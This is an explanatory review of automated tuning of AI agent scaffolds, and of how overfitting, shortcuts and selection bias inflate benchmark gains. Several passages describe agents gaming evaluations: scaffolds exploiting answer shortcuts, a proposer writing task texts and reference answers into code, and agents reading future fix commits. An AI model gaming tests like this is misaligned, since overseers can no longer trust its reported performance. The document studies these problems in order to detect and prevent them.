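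Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 settings, each a combination of optimiser, benchmark and executor. The optimiser was Meta-Harness in 16 settings, SkillOpt in six and AHE in three, and there were 11 executors in all. The search gain was significant in 21 settings. In these, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%, leaving 32% explained by neither. The two together explained more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21. The table averages the published shares for each benchmark. CREATE is a test of creative association that rewards many varied answers.

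| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 settings use ALFWorld or LiveMath, where one pattern or a few recipes solve most tasks. If each benchmark counted equally, the average would be 44% for overfitting and 22% for test-time scaling. On SWE-bench Verified, which most resembles ordinary programming work, the reviewers found an obvious shortcut in only one of the five settings.

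### How far to trust the shares

It can be hard to decide what counts as a shortcut, as the AHE scaffold for LiveMath shows. Ding and colleagues attribute all of its 48.6-point gain to overfitting because its prompt has an explicit rule about the special option. But the rule they print tells the model to choose that option if a strictly stronger true statement exists, which is what the option means, and a mathematician taking the test would reason the same way. The Meta-Harness scaffold is a much clearer case of a shortcut because it returns the option without reading the question. The option is never wrong in LiveMath, so the benchmark would need questions where it is wrong to distinguish a model that applies the rule from one that always picks the option.

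Disabling a shortcut can also remove more than the shortcut. For Qwen3.5-0.8B on LiveMath, HDA attributes 70 points of a 77.1-point gain (91%) to overfitting, but the 21 questions with the special option can account for at most 60 points. Either the agent disabled other mechanisms too, or noise between runs contributed.

The remainder $G$ is even less certain. Ding and colleagues call it an upper bound on general improvement, since it includes every shortcut that the agent missed or could not remove without damaging other parts. A large remainder doesn't guarantee better results on new tasks. In two SWE-bench settings, with Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B as executors, HDA found no shortcuts and no extra computation, so it assigned 100% of the gain to the remainder, but both tuned scaffolds did worse than the starting scaffold on the 50 test tasks.

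Undetected shortcuts and selection bias are both possible reasons. The gains in these two settings came from four and six of the 48 search tasks, and Meta-Harness had returned the candidate with the highest search score, which may partly reflect luck. A significance test that treats the winner as the only candidate does not correct for this luck. HDA has no separate term for it, so $G$ includes it when the agent finds nothing to disable.

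The published percentages also depend on how Ding and colleagues handle overlaps. They cap overfitting's share at 100% and test-time scaling's share at whatever is left. On CREATE, Qwen3.6-35B did better with the starting scaffold and matched computation than with the tuned scaffold, so the raw remainder is negative, but the table lists it as 0%.

### Choosing the winner on validation tasks

A common safeguard is to choose the final candidate by its score on separate validation tasks. Ding and colleagues tested this in all 16 Meta-Harness settings. They scored every candidate on a validation set and showed the proposer only the average. After the search, they ran two candidates on the test tasks, the one with the best search score and the one with the best validation score.

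The candidate chosen by validation did better in 10 settings and worse in 6. Choosing by validation raised the average test score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on LiveMath, and lowered it slightly on CREATE. A fair coin would give at least 10 heads in 16 tosses 23% of the time, so the count is weak evidence that validation helps. The averages on ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified are more encouraging, though the validation sets had only 36 and 24 tasks.

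The effect on LiveMath is small because the 18 validation questions contain the same special option, so the shortcut raises the validation score as much as the search score. On ALFWorld, even the 8-point improvement might not mean less overfitting. The validation games include all six types of chore, so a program with recipes for more of them may simply score higher.

In 14 of the 16 settings, the candidate chosen by validation still gained less on held-out tasks than the candidate with the best search score gained on the search tasks. Ding and colleagues conclude that validation doesn't close the gap, but selection bias would leave some gap even if the choice were perfect. The experiment also can't show what would have happened without validation during the search, because both candidates come from searches in which the proposer saw the validation averages.

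### Keeping the tasks and changing their presentation

HDA finds a shortcut by reading the scaffold. Zhu and colleagues look for one by changing the benchmark. If the company shuffles the sheets in every workbook, the questions and answers stay the same, but the rule about the first sheet stops helping. The starting scaffold may also find shuffled workbooks harder, so the comparison uses gains. With $G(H)$ for the gain of scaffold $H$ over the starting scaffold on the original benchmark, and $G_b(H)$ for its gain after change $b$, the lost gain is

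$$L_b(H) = G(H) - G_b(H).$$

Zhu and colleagues call this gain destruction. Suppose shuffling lowers the starting scaffold's score from 60% to 58% and the tuned scaffold's score from 75% to 62%. The gain from tuning then falls from 15 points to 4, a loss of 11 points.

Developers don't know every shortcut in a benchmark, so they can't remove them all before tuning. Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution (CHASE) therefore adds a second agent, the challenger, to look for them. The challenger reads traces from the starting and tuned scaffolds, then proposes changes in how tasks are presented that should shrink the tuned scaffold's gain over the starting one.

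Each step uses its own tasks. OfficeQA, the set of 246 questions about US Treasury documents, provided 49 for the proposer, 49 for the challenger, 24 in each of three rounds for confirmation, and 76 for a final test. A round runs as follows:

1. The proposer writes new candidates. The loop keeps the one with the highest score on the original benchmark, provided that it loses no more than 5 points of gain under any change already in an archive.
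2. The challenger proposes eight changes. A program rejects invalid ones and duplicates, then selects two of the rest.
3. Both scaffolds run under these two changes on the challenger's tasks. The change that destroys more of the gain goes forward.
4. Both scaffolds run again on the confirmation tasks, because the larger of two noisy losses is probably too high. If the loss is still at least 7.5 points, the change enters the archive, and later candidates have to withstand it.

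The screening program makes seven checks on each change. The question and its answer must stay the same. Undoing the change must give back the original documents, with nothing added, removed or moved between them. The agent must keep the same tools and limits, and the scorer must give the same verdicts on a fixed set of right and wrong answers. The change may affect only the parts of the presentation that the challenger declared, and may not depend on particular questions, answers or splits. Applying it twice must give identical results.

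These checks protect the content, but they can't ensure that a change is harmless to a careful reader. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the challenger gave every search result a new field stating a boundary offset of −10 lines. The text and its line numbers stayed the same. The tuned scaffold's gain fell by 9.8 points on the 15 confirmation questions, so the change entered the archive. But an agent that trusts the field could reasonably conclude that the relevant passage starts somewhere else. The same field with +10 lines had not reduced the gain on an earlier confirmation set, so chance may also have contributed to the drop.

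### A sensitivity without a known cause

The first round on OfficeQA produced a more convincing case. The tuned scaffold had gained 8.2 points on the proposer's questions. The challenger suspected that the scaffold relied on finding units and notes in their usual places around a table, and proposed gathering them before the table. The program made a simpler change: it moved the text of each search result into a differently named field without reordering it. The tuned scaffold then scored 5.1 points below the starting scaffold. Its gain also fell by 7 points on the challenger's questions and 14 on the confirmation questions, so the sensitivity appeared on three sets of tasks.

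CHASE found that the gain depended on the format of the search results, but did not establish why. The position of the units was probably not the reason. Zhu and colleagues later also moved the units and notes, running each question ten times, and the scaffold's score stayed the same.

CHASE's rule for accepting candidates can also reject a good scaffold. One candidate from the second round gained 15.3 points with the original format and 9.2 with the changed one. CHASE rejected it because the difference between those gains, 6.1 points, was just over the limit. The final scaffold gained 4.1 points with the original format and nothing with the changed one, so the rejected candidate was better under both formats on these 49 questions. A rule that required a minimum gain under every format would have kept it.

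On the 76 final questions, the CHASE scaffold beat the starting scaffold by 0.9 points with the original format and 3.5 points with the changed format. Neither difference is clearly above zero. OfficeQA shows that a tuned scaffold can depend on an incidental format, but these differences don't show that removing the dependence produces a much better agent.

### A benchmark with known shortcuts

Nobody knows all the shortcuts in OfficeQA, so Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 arithmetic tasks in which they planted the shortcuts themselves. Each task comes with twelve ledger documents, and only two contain the amounts needed for the answer. In the original version, each of five features appears in seven eighths of the needed documents: a short file name, a shallow folder, an early position in search results, a Markdown table, and relevant records near the top. In a second version,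 each feature appears in only half of the needed documents, the same share as among the other documents, so the features no longer help to find the right ones.

The table gives average scores on 208 held-out tasks, with three runs each. Zhu and colleagues ran a reduced version of HarnessEvolve, an optimiser that screens edits for task-specific content and selects scaffolds using held-out tasks. One search selected its candidates using the version of the benchmark without shortcuts.

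| Scaffold | Original version | Shortcuts removed | Gain, original | Gain, shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 81.9% | 15.2% | | |
| Meta-Harness | 82.1% | 19.9% | +0.2 | +4.6 |
| HarnessCompass | 80.4% | 14.7% | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | +11.7 | +3.0 |
| Search with access | 83.0% | 32.7% | +1.1 | +17.5 |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | +5.3 | +23.1 |

Someone choosing by an ordinary held-out test would have picked HarnessEvolve, which gained 11.7 points on tasks not used to tune it. Removing the shortcuts reduces that gain by 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.9).

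The starting scaffold also fell by 67 points, although nobody had tuned it to use the shortcuts. The agent can search only four times and open files only six times, and each opening shows half of a document. The agent probably runs out of attempts when the records it needs appear late in the results and low in the file. The second version is therefore much harder as well as free of shortcuts, and a scaffold has far more room to improve on it.

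We can allow for this by comparing the share of the starting scaffold's failures that each tuned scaffold fixed, minus any new failures. CHASE fixed 29% in the original version and 27% with the shortcuts removed, so its gain of 23.1 points is about the same improvement on a harder test. HarnessEvolve fixed 65% in the original version and 4% without the shortcuts, so the extra difficulty can't explain its loss.

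CHASE scored 5.6 points higher than the search that had access to the shortcut-free version. This is surprising because that search could choose its candidates by the same score used to compare the two. The gap might be due to luck in what the proposer suggested. Each method produced only one scaffold, and the confidence intervals don't account for how much the result of a second search would differ.

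### Twenty-one programming tasks

Zhu and colleagues also tried CHASE on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of bug fixes and new features in real repositories. They used its 51 hardest tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as executor and five runs per task. They assigned 10 tasks each to the proposer, the challenger and the confirmation step, and used the remaining 21 for the final test.

The change that entered the archive marks the beginning and end of the issue text and reverses the order of the fields in the output of each command. All the information stays available under the same names. On the 21 final tasks, each scaffold had 105 runs:

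| Scaffold | Successes, original presentation | Successes, changed presentation | Gain, original | Gain, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 59 | 60 | | |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 | +8.6 | +3.8 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 | +11.4 | +10.5 |

The CHASE scaffold is better than the starting one, with an interval for the improvement of 1.9 to 22.9 points on the original presentation, and it used 22% fewer tokens. But the gain that HarnessEvolve lost is equal to five runs out of 105. The intervals for the differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve include zero, so these tasks can't show which optimiser is better.

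It is also doubtful that the archived change exposed a shortcut. Under the change, the scaffold's gain grew by 16 points on the challenger's 10 tasks but shrank by 16 points, from +8 to −8, on the 10 confirmation tasks. The change entered the archive because only the second result counted. If noise between runs is as large as for the workbook agent with 20 uncertain questions, each of these figures has a standard error of about 9 points, not counting variation from which tasks were drawn. A change with no consistent effect could produce two such opposite results. The search also used the same 10 confirmation tasks in every round, instead of fresh ones as on OfficeQA.

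Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee that would remove such doubts if the test sets were large enough. Suppose the archive contains $m$ versions of the benchmark, including the original and one without any shortcuts, and the final test has $n$ tasks. With probability at least $1-\alpha/2$, the gain that the scaffold loses when the shortcuts are removed is at most the largest measured loss plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4m/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

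With two versions and 95% probability, the extra term is 68 points for the 76 OfficeQA questions and 129 points for the 21 programming tasks. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 3,500 tasks. The bound is looser still if reaching the shortcut-free version requires combining several archived changes. If the archive lacks a change that matters, the theorem gives no guarantee about the corresponding shortcut.

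### When real tasks share the regularity

A developer could object that these tests penalize sensible adaptation when the company's own documents follow the benchmark's conventions, as with the earlier rule about column F. Zhu and colleagues accept this objection only for features that the deployment guarantees. For other features, the developer has to find out whether real tasks follow the same pattern.

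Some shortcuts can be expected to fail outside the benchmark even without measurement. Zhu and colleagues mention that agents in SWE-bench Verified could once read later versions of the repository, including the commit that fixed the bug. A scaffold that looks for this commit will score well on the benchmark's held-out tasks, but it won't find a fix for a new bug because nobody has written one yet.

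For LiveMath, the answer depends on how often the special option appears outside the benchmark. If a share $m$ of real questions contain it, and it is always right, the scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B should answer about

$$m + 0.31\,(1-m)$$

of all questions correctly. With the 43% of the test set, this gives the observed score of 60%. People with a mathematical question of their own don't offer the model a list of options, let alone this one, so $m$ is presumably zero and the score to expect is nearer 31%.

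A household robot could use much of the ALFWorld program's table of objects, since fridges cool things in real kitchens too and tomatoes are often on the counter. But the program's fixed sentence patterns would fail as soon as someone phrased a request in their own words. Calling the whole program overfitted hides this difference. Disabling the table and the sentence patterns separately, then testing with rephrased requests, would show which parts are worth keeping.

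The order of fields in a command's output is the hardest case. No specification guarantees it, but a company that runs the same agent software every day will see the same order until an update changes it. Whether it matters that a scaffold relies on the order depends on who controls the updates and whether anyone would notice a drop in quality. Staying on one software version might take less work than tuning the scaffold again.

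When neither a specification nor common sense settles the question, the developer can estimate how often a regularity holds by checking a random sample of past requests. A sample of 200 gives an estimate within about 7 percentage points of the true rate. For the workbook agent, the developer would count how many of the 200 requests could be answered from the first sheet.

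## When a tuned scaffold helps on new tasks

Some tuned scaffolds improve an agent's performance on tasks that were not used in the tuning. These tasks may come from the same benchmark, from other code repositories or users, or from other benchmarks. The model that carries out the tasks may also differ from the one used in the tuning.

### 450 more tasks from the same benchmark

*HarnessCompass*, mentioned earlier for its mild overfitting, has one of the largest tests on new tasks of the same kind. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew 50 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified for the search and kept the other 450 for testing. The starting scaffold had a short prompt and one tool for running shell commands. The loop decides whether to accept a new version by its score on the search tasks, so the test scores did not affect the tuning. Each published test score corresponds to a whole number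 of solved tasks, which suggests one run per task.

Every edit must pass what the paper calls a generalization gate. An edit may not name a task, a test or a private function from the code under repair, and the scaffold's code may not branch on words that occur only in particular tasks. Advice must include a condition that the agent can check on an unseen task. After each failed run, the optimiser also prompts the executor to report what was hard to use in the scaffold, and keeps a complaint only if the trace supports it. The optimiser tunes the tools and control code separately from the prompts and memory, then merges the useful edits.

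Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added these three parts one at a time. They also ran Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) from the same starting scaffold.

| Scaffold | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Search gain | Held-out gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 54.0% | 51.6% | | | |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% | +9.0 | +3.1 | −5.9 |
| Gate only | 62.0% | 58.4% | +8.0 | +6.8 | −1.2 |
| Gate and complaints | 66.0% | 55.8% | +12.0 | +4.2 | −7.8 |
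| All three parts | 66.0% | 60.4% | +12.0 | +8.8 | −3.2 |

The full version solved 40 more of the 450 tasks than the starting scaffold, far more than noise would explain. The differences between the tuned versions are less certain, and the drop from 58.4% to 55.8% when the loop began to use complaints could be chance. If two scaffolds have different outcomes on 20% of tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 2 points. Each row also comes from a single search, and another search might have given a different result.

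The table also has no row for the same loop without the gate, so it can't show how much the gate contributes. AHE is the nearest substitute, but it differs in other ways. HarnessCompass took 5 iterations to AHE's 20, but each HarnessCompass iteration runs three scaffolds on the search tasks, so it was not clearly faster.

The test tasks come from the same twelve repositories as the search tasks, and 231 of the 500 tasks are from Django. Advice that suits Django could therefore help on many held-out tasks, even if it doesn't name any function or test.

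### Held-out scores that chose the edits

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, report larger gains on what they call held-out tasks. They used 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, leaving out those that need images or unstable websites, and ran each task twice. Each of three models tuned its own scaffold, starting from a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. The published percentages are consistent with a split into 43 search tasks and 21 others.

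| Executor | Search tasks, before and after | "Held-out" tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0%, 50.0% | 40.5%, 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1%, 36.0% | 23.8%, 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7%, 57.0% | 42.9%, 57.1% |

In each round, the proposer writes several edits, and the loop runs each one on both sets. It accepts edits that raise at least one score and lower neither. The proposer never sees traces from the 21 tasks, but the loop uses their scores to select edits, so they are validation scores and the experiment has no test set.

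The loop rejects any edit that lowers the measured score, so lucky results can accumulate. MiniMax gained nine successes in 42 runs on these tasks, and the other two models gained six each. If an agent has an even chance on 40% of the tasks, like the earlier workbook agent with 20 uncertain questions, two measurements of the same scaffold will typically differ by about three successes in 42. A gain of six from the best of many edits could therefore be largely luck. A gain of nine is harder to explain by luck, though the true gain is probably smaller than the measured 21 percentage points.

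The edits look like general repairs. Under the starting scaffold, Qwen3.5 wrote a required script, repeatedly failed to edit it, then deleted it and stopped. After a tool error, the tuned scaffold reminds the model to check that the required files exist. With this scaffold, Qwen3.5 restored the script on the same task and passed. The reminder might well help on other tasks, but measuring how much would require a third set of tasks.

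### New repositories and new users

In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the search, validation and test sets more strictly. On SWE-Bench Pro, the search tasks all came from one Python repository, the validation tasks from two others and the test tasks from three more. On GAIA2, where an agent handles requests in a simulated smartphone, each set covered different fictional users. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has no natural groups, so they split its 89 tasks at random.

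AutoSaddler runs the current scaffold on a small batch of search tasks. A coding agent reads the traces and the scaffold's source code to find what went wrong, then writes a patch. If the patch raises the score on that batch, the loop also scores the patched scaffold on the validation set. Another agent records which tasks the patch fixed or broke, and the next candidate can combine parts of several earlier ones. The loop returns the candidate with the best validation score.

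Claude Opus 4.6 was both the executor and the proposer. The searches started from existing agents: SWE-agent for the repositories, Terminus 2 for the terminal tasks and the default agent for GAIA2. Park and colleagues ran one search per method, then ran each resulting scaffold three times on the test tasks.

| Test tasks | Search tasks | Starting | GEPA | Meta-Harness | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
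| GAIA2, three new users (300) | 75, one user | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 62.0% |
| Ansible, Python (96) | 79, qutebrowser | 40.6% | 50.0% | 36.9% | 58.0% |
| Flipt, Go (85) | same search | 31.0% | 32.2% | 31.3% | 36.5% |
| Element-web, TypeScript (56) | same search | 41.1% | 45.2% | 38.7% | 43.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (40) | 30, random | 40.0% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

AutoSaddler's gains of 9.0 points on GAIA2 and 9.6 points on the three repositories combined are among the strongest evidence that tuning can help beyond the kind of task it was done on. Almost three quarters of the repository gain comes from Ansible, which is written in Python, like the search repository. The 2.4-point gain on Element-web could be noise. Three repositories are too few to show that the programming language explains the difference, but a company that tunes on its Python code should test separately on its TypeScript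 code.

Because a single search could succeed by luck, Park and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the GAIA2 user with 112 test tasks. Two searches on the same search tasks raised the score on those test tasks by 9.2 and 7.1 points, and a third search, on a different user's tasks, raised it by 5.9. All three gains are relative to one measurement of the starting scaffold, whose score varied by about 5 points between runs. Even so, three successes make it unlikely that the result depends on one lucky search or one user.

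The result on Terminal-Bench is weaker. AutoSaddler's validation score rose by 21 points, or four of 19 tasks. The published test scores cover two AutoSaddler candidates, which gained 5 and 10 points, and the headline figure is the larger gain. The difference between the two candidates is two of the 40 test tasks.

When a GAIA2 search ran without two safeguards, the validation set and the recorded lessons, tuning lowered the score from 53.0% for the starting scaffold to 50.6% for the final one. One of the search's patches added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary message tool. After that patch, the share of previously solved validation tasks that the scaffold failed rose from 8% to 22%.

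Meta-Harness hardly improved on the starting scaffolds, with changes of +0.2 points on GAIA2, −2.0 on the repositories and +3.3 on Terminal-Bench. Park and colleagues adapted it to these benchmarks themselves and gave it the search and validation tasks as one set, because it has no separate validation step. They matched the number of task runs, so it had 8 rounds on the repositories, compared with about 20 in a typical search. Its results might improve with more rounds and a validation set.

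### Five benchmarks that the optimiser never used

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* tests transfer to the most distant tasks. Its author, Qiankai Xu, mixed tasks from five benchmarks covering terminal work, smartphone requests, questions about Treasury documents, banking conversations and programming. Each benchmark supplied 60 tasks for tuning, and the tuning loop used each task once over five rounds. The starting scaffold was a 49-line program with a short prompt, a shell tool and nothing to handle long outputs or commands that hang.

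The loop accepts each new version as long as it runs, without comparing scores. This is risky, but it means the final scaffold's score can't result from picking the best of many candidates. Xu had compared batch sizes on held-out tasks from two of the benchmarks, so those scores may have influenced the set-up slightly.

On 339 held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained an average of 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.1). GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of 5.0 points (1.5 to 8.6) over three searches, whose scores differed by less than a point. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, but the confidence interval includes zero. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points.

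Xu then ran the scaffold from the first GPT-5.6 Sol search on five other benchmarks, once per task. The table includes Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI's engineers built, running the same model.

| New benchmark | Tasks | Starting runs stopped by too much text | Starting | Tuned | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 100 | 1% | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSWE (new software features) | 53 | 4% | 62.3 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
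| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 100 | 65% | 34.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| APEX-Agents (office work) | 100 | 2% | 49.6 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Claw-Eval (mixed services and media) | 100 | 2% | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.5 |

The average gain was 12.5 points, but 11.2 of them came from BrowseComp-Plus. Its collection of about 100,000 web pages is stored as files, and a broad search can print tens of millions of characters. The starting scaffold passed all that text to the model, exceeded the input limit and stopped. The tuned scaffold shortens long outputs, so the model can narrow its search and continue. With it, the model correctly answered 57 of the 65 questions on which the starting scaffold had stopped this way. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

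The 12-point gain across five new benchmarks could also be described as one repair that solved a serious problem on one of them, BrowseComp-Plus. This second description gives a better idea of what to expect elsewhere. The gain is still real, because the optimiser had no information about BrowseComp-Plus and the repair came from tasks where such failures were much rarer.

### New tasks and a new executor at once

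The test of AHE on five other model configurations reused its tuning tasks, so it can't show whether a scaffold still helps when both the tasks and the model change. Two of the studies above test this. Park and colleagues took the scaffold tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 and ran it with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 300 GAIA2 test tasks. The score rose from 30.0% to 35.6%. In the same test, the scaffolds from GEPA and Meta-Harness raised the score by 1.4 and 0.2 points.

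With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the HarnessCompass scaffold gained only 3.4 points on the held-out tasks, but Sonnet had less room to improve, because it already solved 70% of them. The table therefore gives the share of the starting scaffold's failures that each tuned scaffold removed, net of new failures:

| Scaffold | Model used in tuning | New model |
|---|---|---|
| HarnessCompass, held-out tasks | GPT-5.4: 18% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 11% |
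| AutoSaddler, GAIA2 test tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 19% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 8% |

In both studies, the new model gained roughly half as much as the original. Sonnet's gain is less than two standard errors from zero if 20% of outcomes change, so the evidence for transfer to Haiku is stronger. In *SEAGym*, by contrast, scaffolds lost points when moved between GLM and GPT-5.4, so a developer who changes the model should rerun the starting scaffold for comparison.

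### Whether it helps to start from a weak scaffold

Tuning can help on new tasks when the starting scaffold is poor and has obvious mistakes to fix. On the new benchmarks, Xu's tuned scaffold scored 12 points above the 49-line program but 0.3 points below Codex, with an interval of −3.6 to +2.8. Most of the gain therefore came from automatically rebuilding features that engineers had already put into Codex, such as limits on output length. This is much more useful to someone with no good scaffold than to someone who already uses Codex. Xu didn't tune Codex itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much the same optimiser could improve it.

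Results within one benchmark fit the same pattern. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found one of their largest gains on the Sphinx repository, where the starting scaffold solved 35.2% of the tasks and the tuned one solved 58.0%. The score barely moved on scikit-learn, which started at 73.4%. These figures include the search tasks, and repositories whose starting scores were low by chance would tend to improve anyway.

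The earlier experiment by Zhou, Peng and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Tuning from a three-word skill produced large gains on business workflows but none on customer-service tasks. A weak start is neither necessary nor sufficient for gains. AutoSaddler improved SWE-agent and two other working agents by 9 to 10 points, but the flat result on 34 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks came from a starting scaffold with only a shell tool, which the models could already use well.

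### Whether varied search tasks help

A proposer that sees several kinds of task may write more general rules. Xu's main experiment relies on this idea but has no comparison with a search on one benchmark. The paper cites *SEAGym* and another benchmark study, *Evo-Bench*, as evidence that the variety of search tasks affects the result.

Some of Xu's smaller exploratory searches used only GAIA2 or only Terminal-Bench 2.1, and others drew half of each batch from each benchmark. Averaged over four batch sizes, the scaffolds tuned only on GAIA2 scored 48.0% on its held-out tasks, and the mixed ones scored 43.5%. On Terminal-Bench, the averages were 83.5% and 81.3%. These results show no sign that mixing helped, although the mixed searches ran each task once and the others ran it twice. AutoSaddler's gains also came from search sets with a single user or a single repository.

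The number of traces the proposer reads before each edit may matter more. Each GAIA2 search used 120 runs on 60 tasks, and only the number of updates varied.

| Runs read per update | Updates | Search gain | Held-out gain | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | +23.3 | +3 | −20.3 |
| 24 | 5 | +16.7 | +10 | −6.7 |
| 60 | 2 | +8.3 | +4 | −4.3 |
| 120 | 1 | +8.3 | −1 | −9.3 |

With 12 runs per update, the proposer wrote the text and reference answers of search tasks into the scaffold's code, which explains the large search gain. The held-out gains are less certain, since each comes from one search and has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points. On Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.6 Sol, held-out scores rose by 6 to 15 points at every batch size, and small batches did no worse than large ones.

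Variety is better supported when it means covering the important kinds of task. After the five rounds, Xu continued tuning the GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold on Claw-Eval and mixed in a few tasks that it had already solved. In the last round, these included four GAIA2 tasks from three of that benchmark's five categories. The proposer used them to derive a rule that ends a task as soon as the agent has messaged the user. On held-out tasks, successes stayed at 38 in the three categories the proposer had seen but fell from 9 to 0 in the other two, because one of those requires the agent to keep working after a message. This wasn't a planned experiment, but the text of the rule explains why the losses were in the unseen categories.

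### Whether general repairs carry over best

The successful scaffolds in these studies mostly contain repairs that could apply to almost any task, such as limits on output length and running time, or a check that the required files exist. Xu measured how much these repairs contributed by running the starting and tuned scaffolds on the same tasks and sorting the gains by how the worse run had ended. For GPT-5.6 Sol, about half of the 5-point gain came from runs that had ended in an error, half from runs that had timed out, and none from runs that had ended in a wrong answer. For GLM-5.3, runs that had ended in a wrong answer contributed 3.3 of the 5.3 points, so fixing errors can't explain every gain.

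Extra computation is another possible explanation, because the scaffold from the first GPT-5.6 Sol search makes the model review most of its answers in a fresh conversation. But the scaffold from the second search has no such review and scored just as well on the held-out tasks. All three searches added limits on outputs and commands and a way to shorten long histories, so those repairs are the more likely cause.

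General repairs can still do harm. GPT-5.6 Luna also added a way to shorten the history, but its version deleted the user's request in 89 of 100 held-out GAIA2 runs, and the agent often went on inspecting the environment until time ran out. The proposer wrongly treated the longer runs as useless repetition and cut the history further. The loop didn't check scores, so it accepted each of these changes.

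Park and colleagues found that code changes and text changes fixed similar shares of the failed tasks in their search batches (55% and 58%), but code changes broke 8% of the tasks that had passed, while text changes broke 17%. This fits the idea that repairing a tool disturbs other tasks less than adding an instruction does. However, AutoSaddler is set to make code changes in its first pass through the search tasks and text changes later, so the difference could also come from the stage of the search.

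### Whether the same failure comes up again

Repairs help most consistently where the failures they prevent are common. The same tuned scaffold gained 56 points on BrowseComp-Plus, where excess text had stopped 65% of the starting runs, but gained hardly anything on three of the four benchmarks where such stops were rare. In the later tuning on Claw-Eval, most failures involved images and videos. Changing how the agent views them raised scores on the 34 held-out multimedia tasks by 10.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.0 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Over all 100 tasks, the gains were only 2.5 and 2.8 points, with intervals that include zero. The memory for the online shop also fits this pattern, because its main repair prevented a failure that kept recurring in the test tasks.

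Whether the same failure recurs can also explain why similarity between benchmarks is a poor guide to transfer. BrowseComp-Plus has little in common with terminal work or banking conversations, but its searches can overwhelm the same simple starting scaffold with text. Scores on SWE-bench Verified did not improve, even though it resembles the programming tasks in the search set, because excess text stopped the starting scaffold on only 1% of its tasks.

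None of these studies deliberately varied how often a failure recurs, so recurrence could explain the results but hasn't been tested. A simple test would be to add only the output-length limit to the 49-line scaffold and run it on the same ten benchmarks. If the explanation is right, this change should recover most of the 56 points on BrowseComp-Plus and barely change scores on benchmarks without long outputs.

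## How to check a tuned scaffold on held-out tasks

Much of a sound check has to happen before tuning starts, because a careful final comparison can't correct for a bad split or for the developer choosing which candidate to report after seeing the scores.

### Decisions to make before tuning

The developer first groups tasks that share a workbook, repository, customer or source article, and puts each whole group in the search, validation or test set, so that a note about one workbook can't raise the test score. When Lumer and colleagues tested their tuned prompts, the gain was 0.112 on 96 new questions about topics in the search set, compared with 0.079 on the new topics in the test set. With so few questions the difference could be noise, but one would expect a split that ignores topics to overstate the gain in this way.

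Grouping has a price, because tasks in the same group tend to succeed or fail together. If each group has $m$ tasks and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With five questions per workbook and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so 100 questions are worth about 56 independent ones.

Next, the developer writes down how many candidates to try, how often to run each task, how to choose the winner, and when to keep the starting scaffold instead. The plan should also cover crashes. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue et al., 2026) reruns a task if the sandbox fails or the grader times out. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026), allows two reruns. If both fail, the task scores zero but stays in the average. Dropping such tasks would inflate the score,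 because most of them are hard.

The proposer must have no access to the test tasks, their traces or their scores. Telling it not to look is weak protection if it can open files, and *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* leaves the addition of a technical barrier for future work. Storing the test set on a machine that the proposer can't reach is safer. The executor's access should also be limited. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu placed the reference answers and grading tests in the environment only after the agent had finished, then used a script to search the traces for signs of cheating.

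### Freezing the scaffold and testing it once

Freezing the scaffold means keeping its prompts, skills, memory, tools and code fixed, along with the model version, its settings and the step limit. If the agent keeps adding to its memory during the test, each task changes the scaffold for the next one.

Both scaffolds should then run on the test tasks during the same period, because an old score for the starting scaffold may no longer be valid. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* reports two evaluations of an unchanged scaffold on AppWorld that differed by about 9 points. If the tuned scaffold uses much more computation, the comparison also needs a baseline that uses the same amount.

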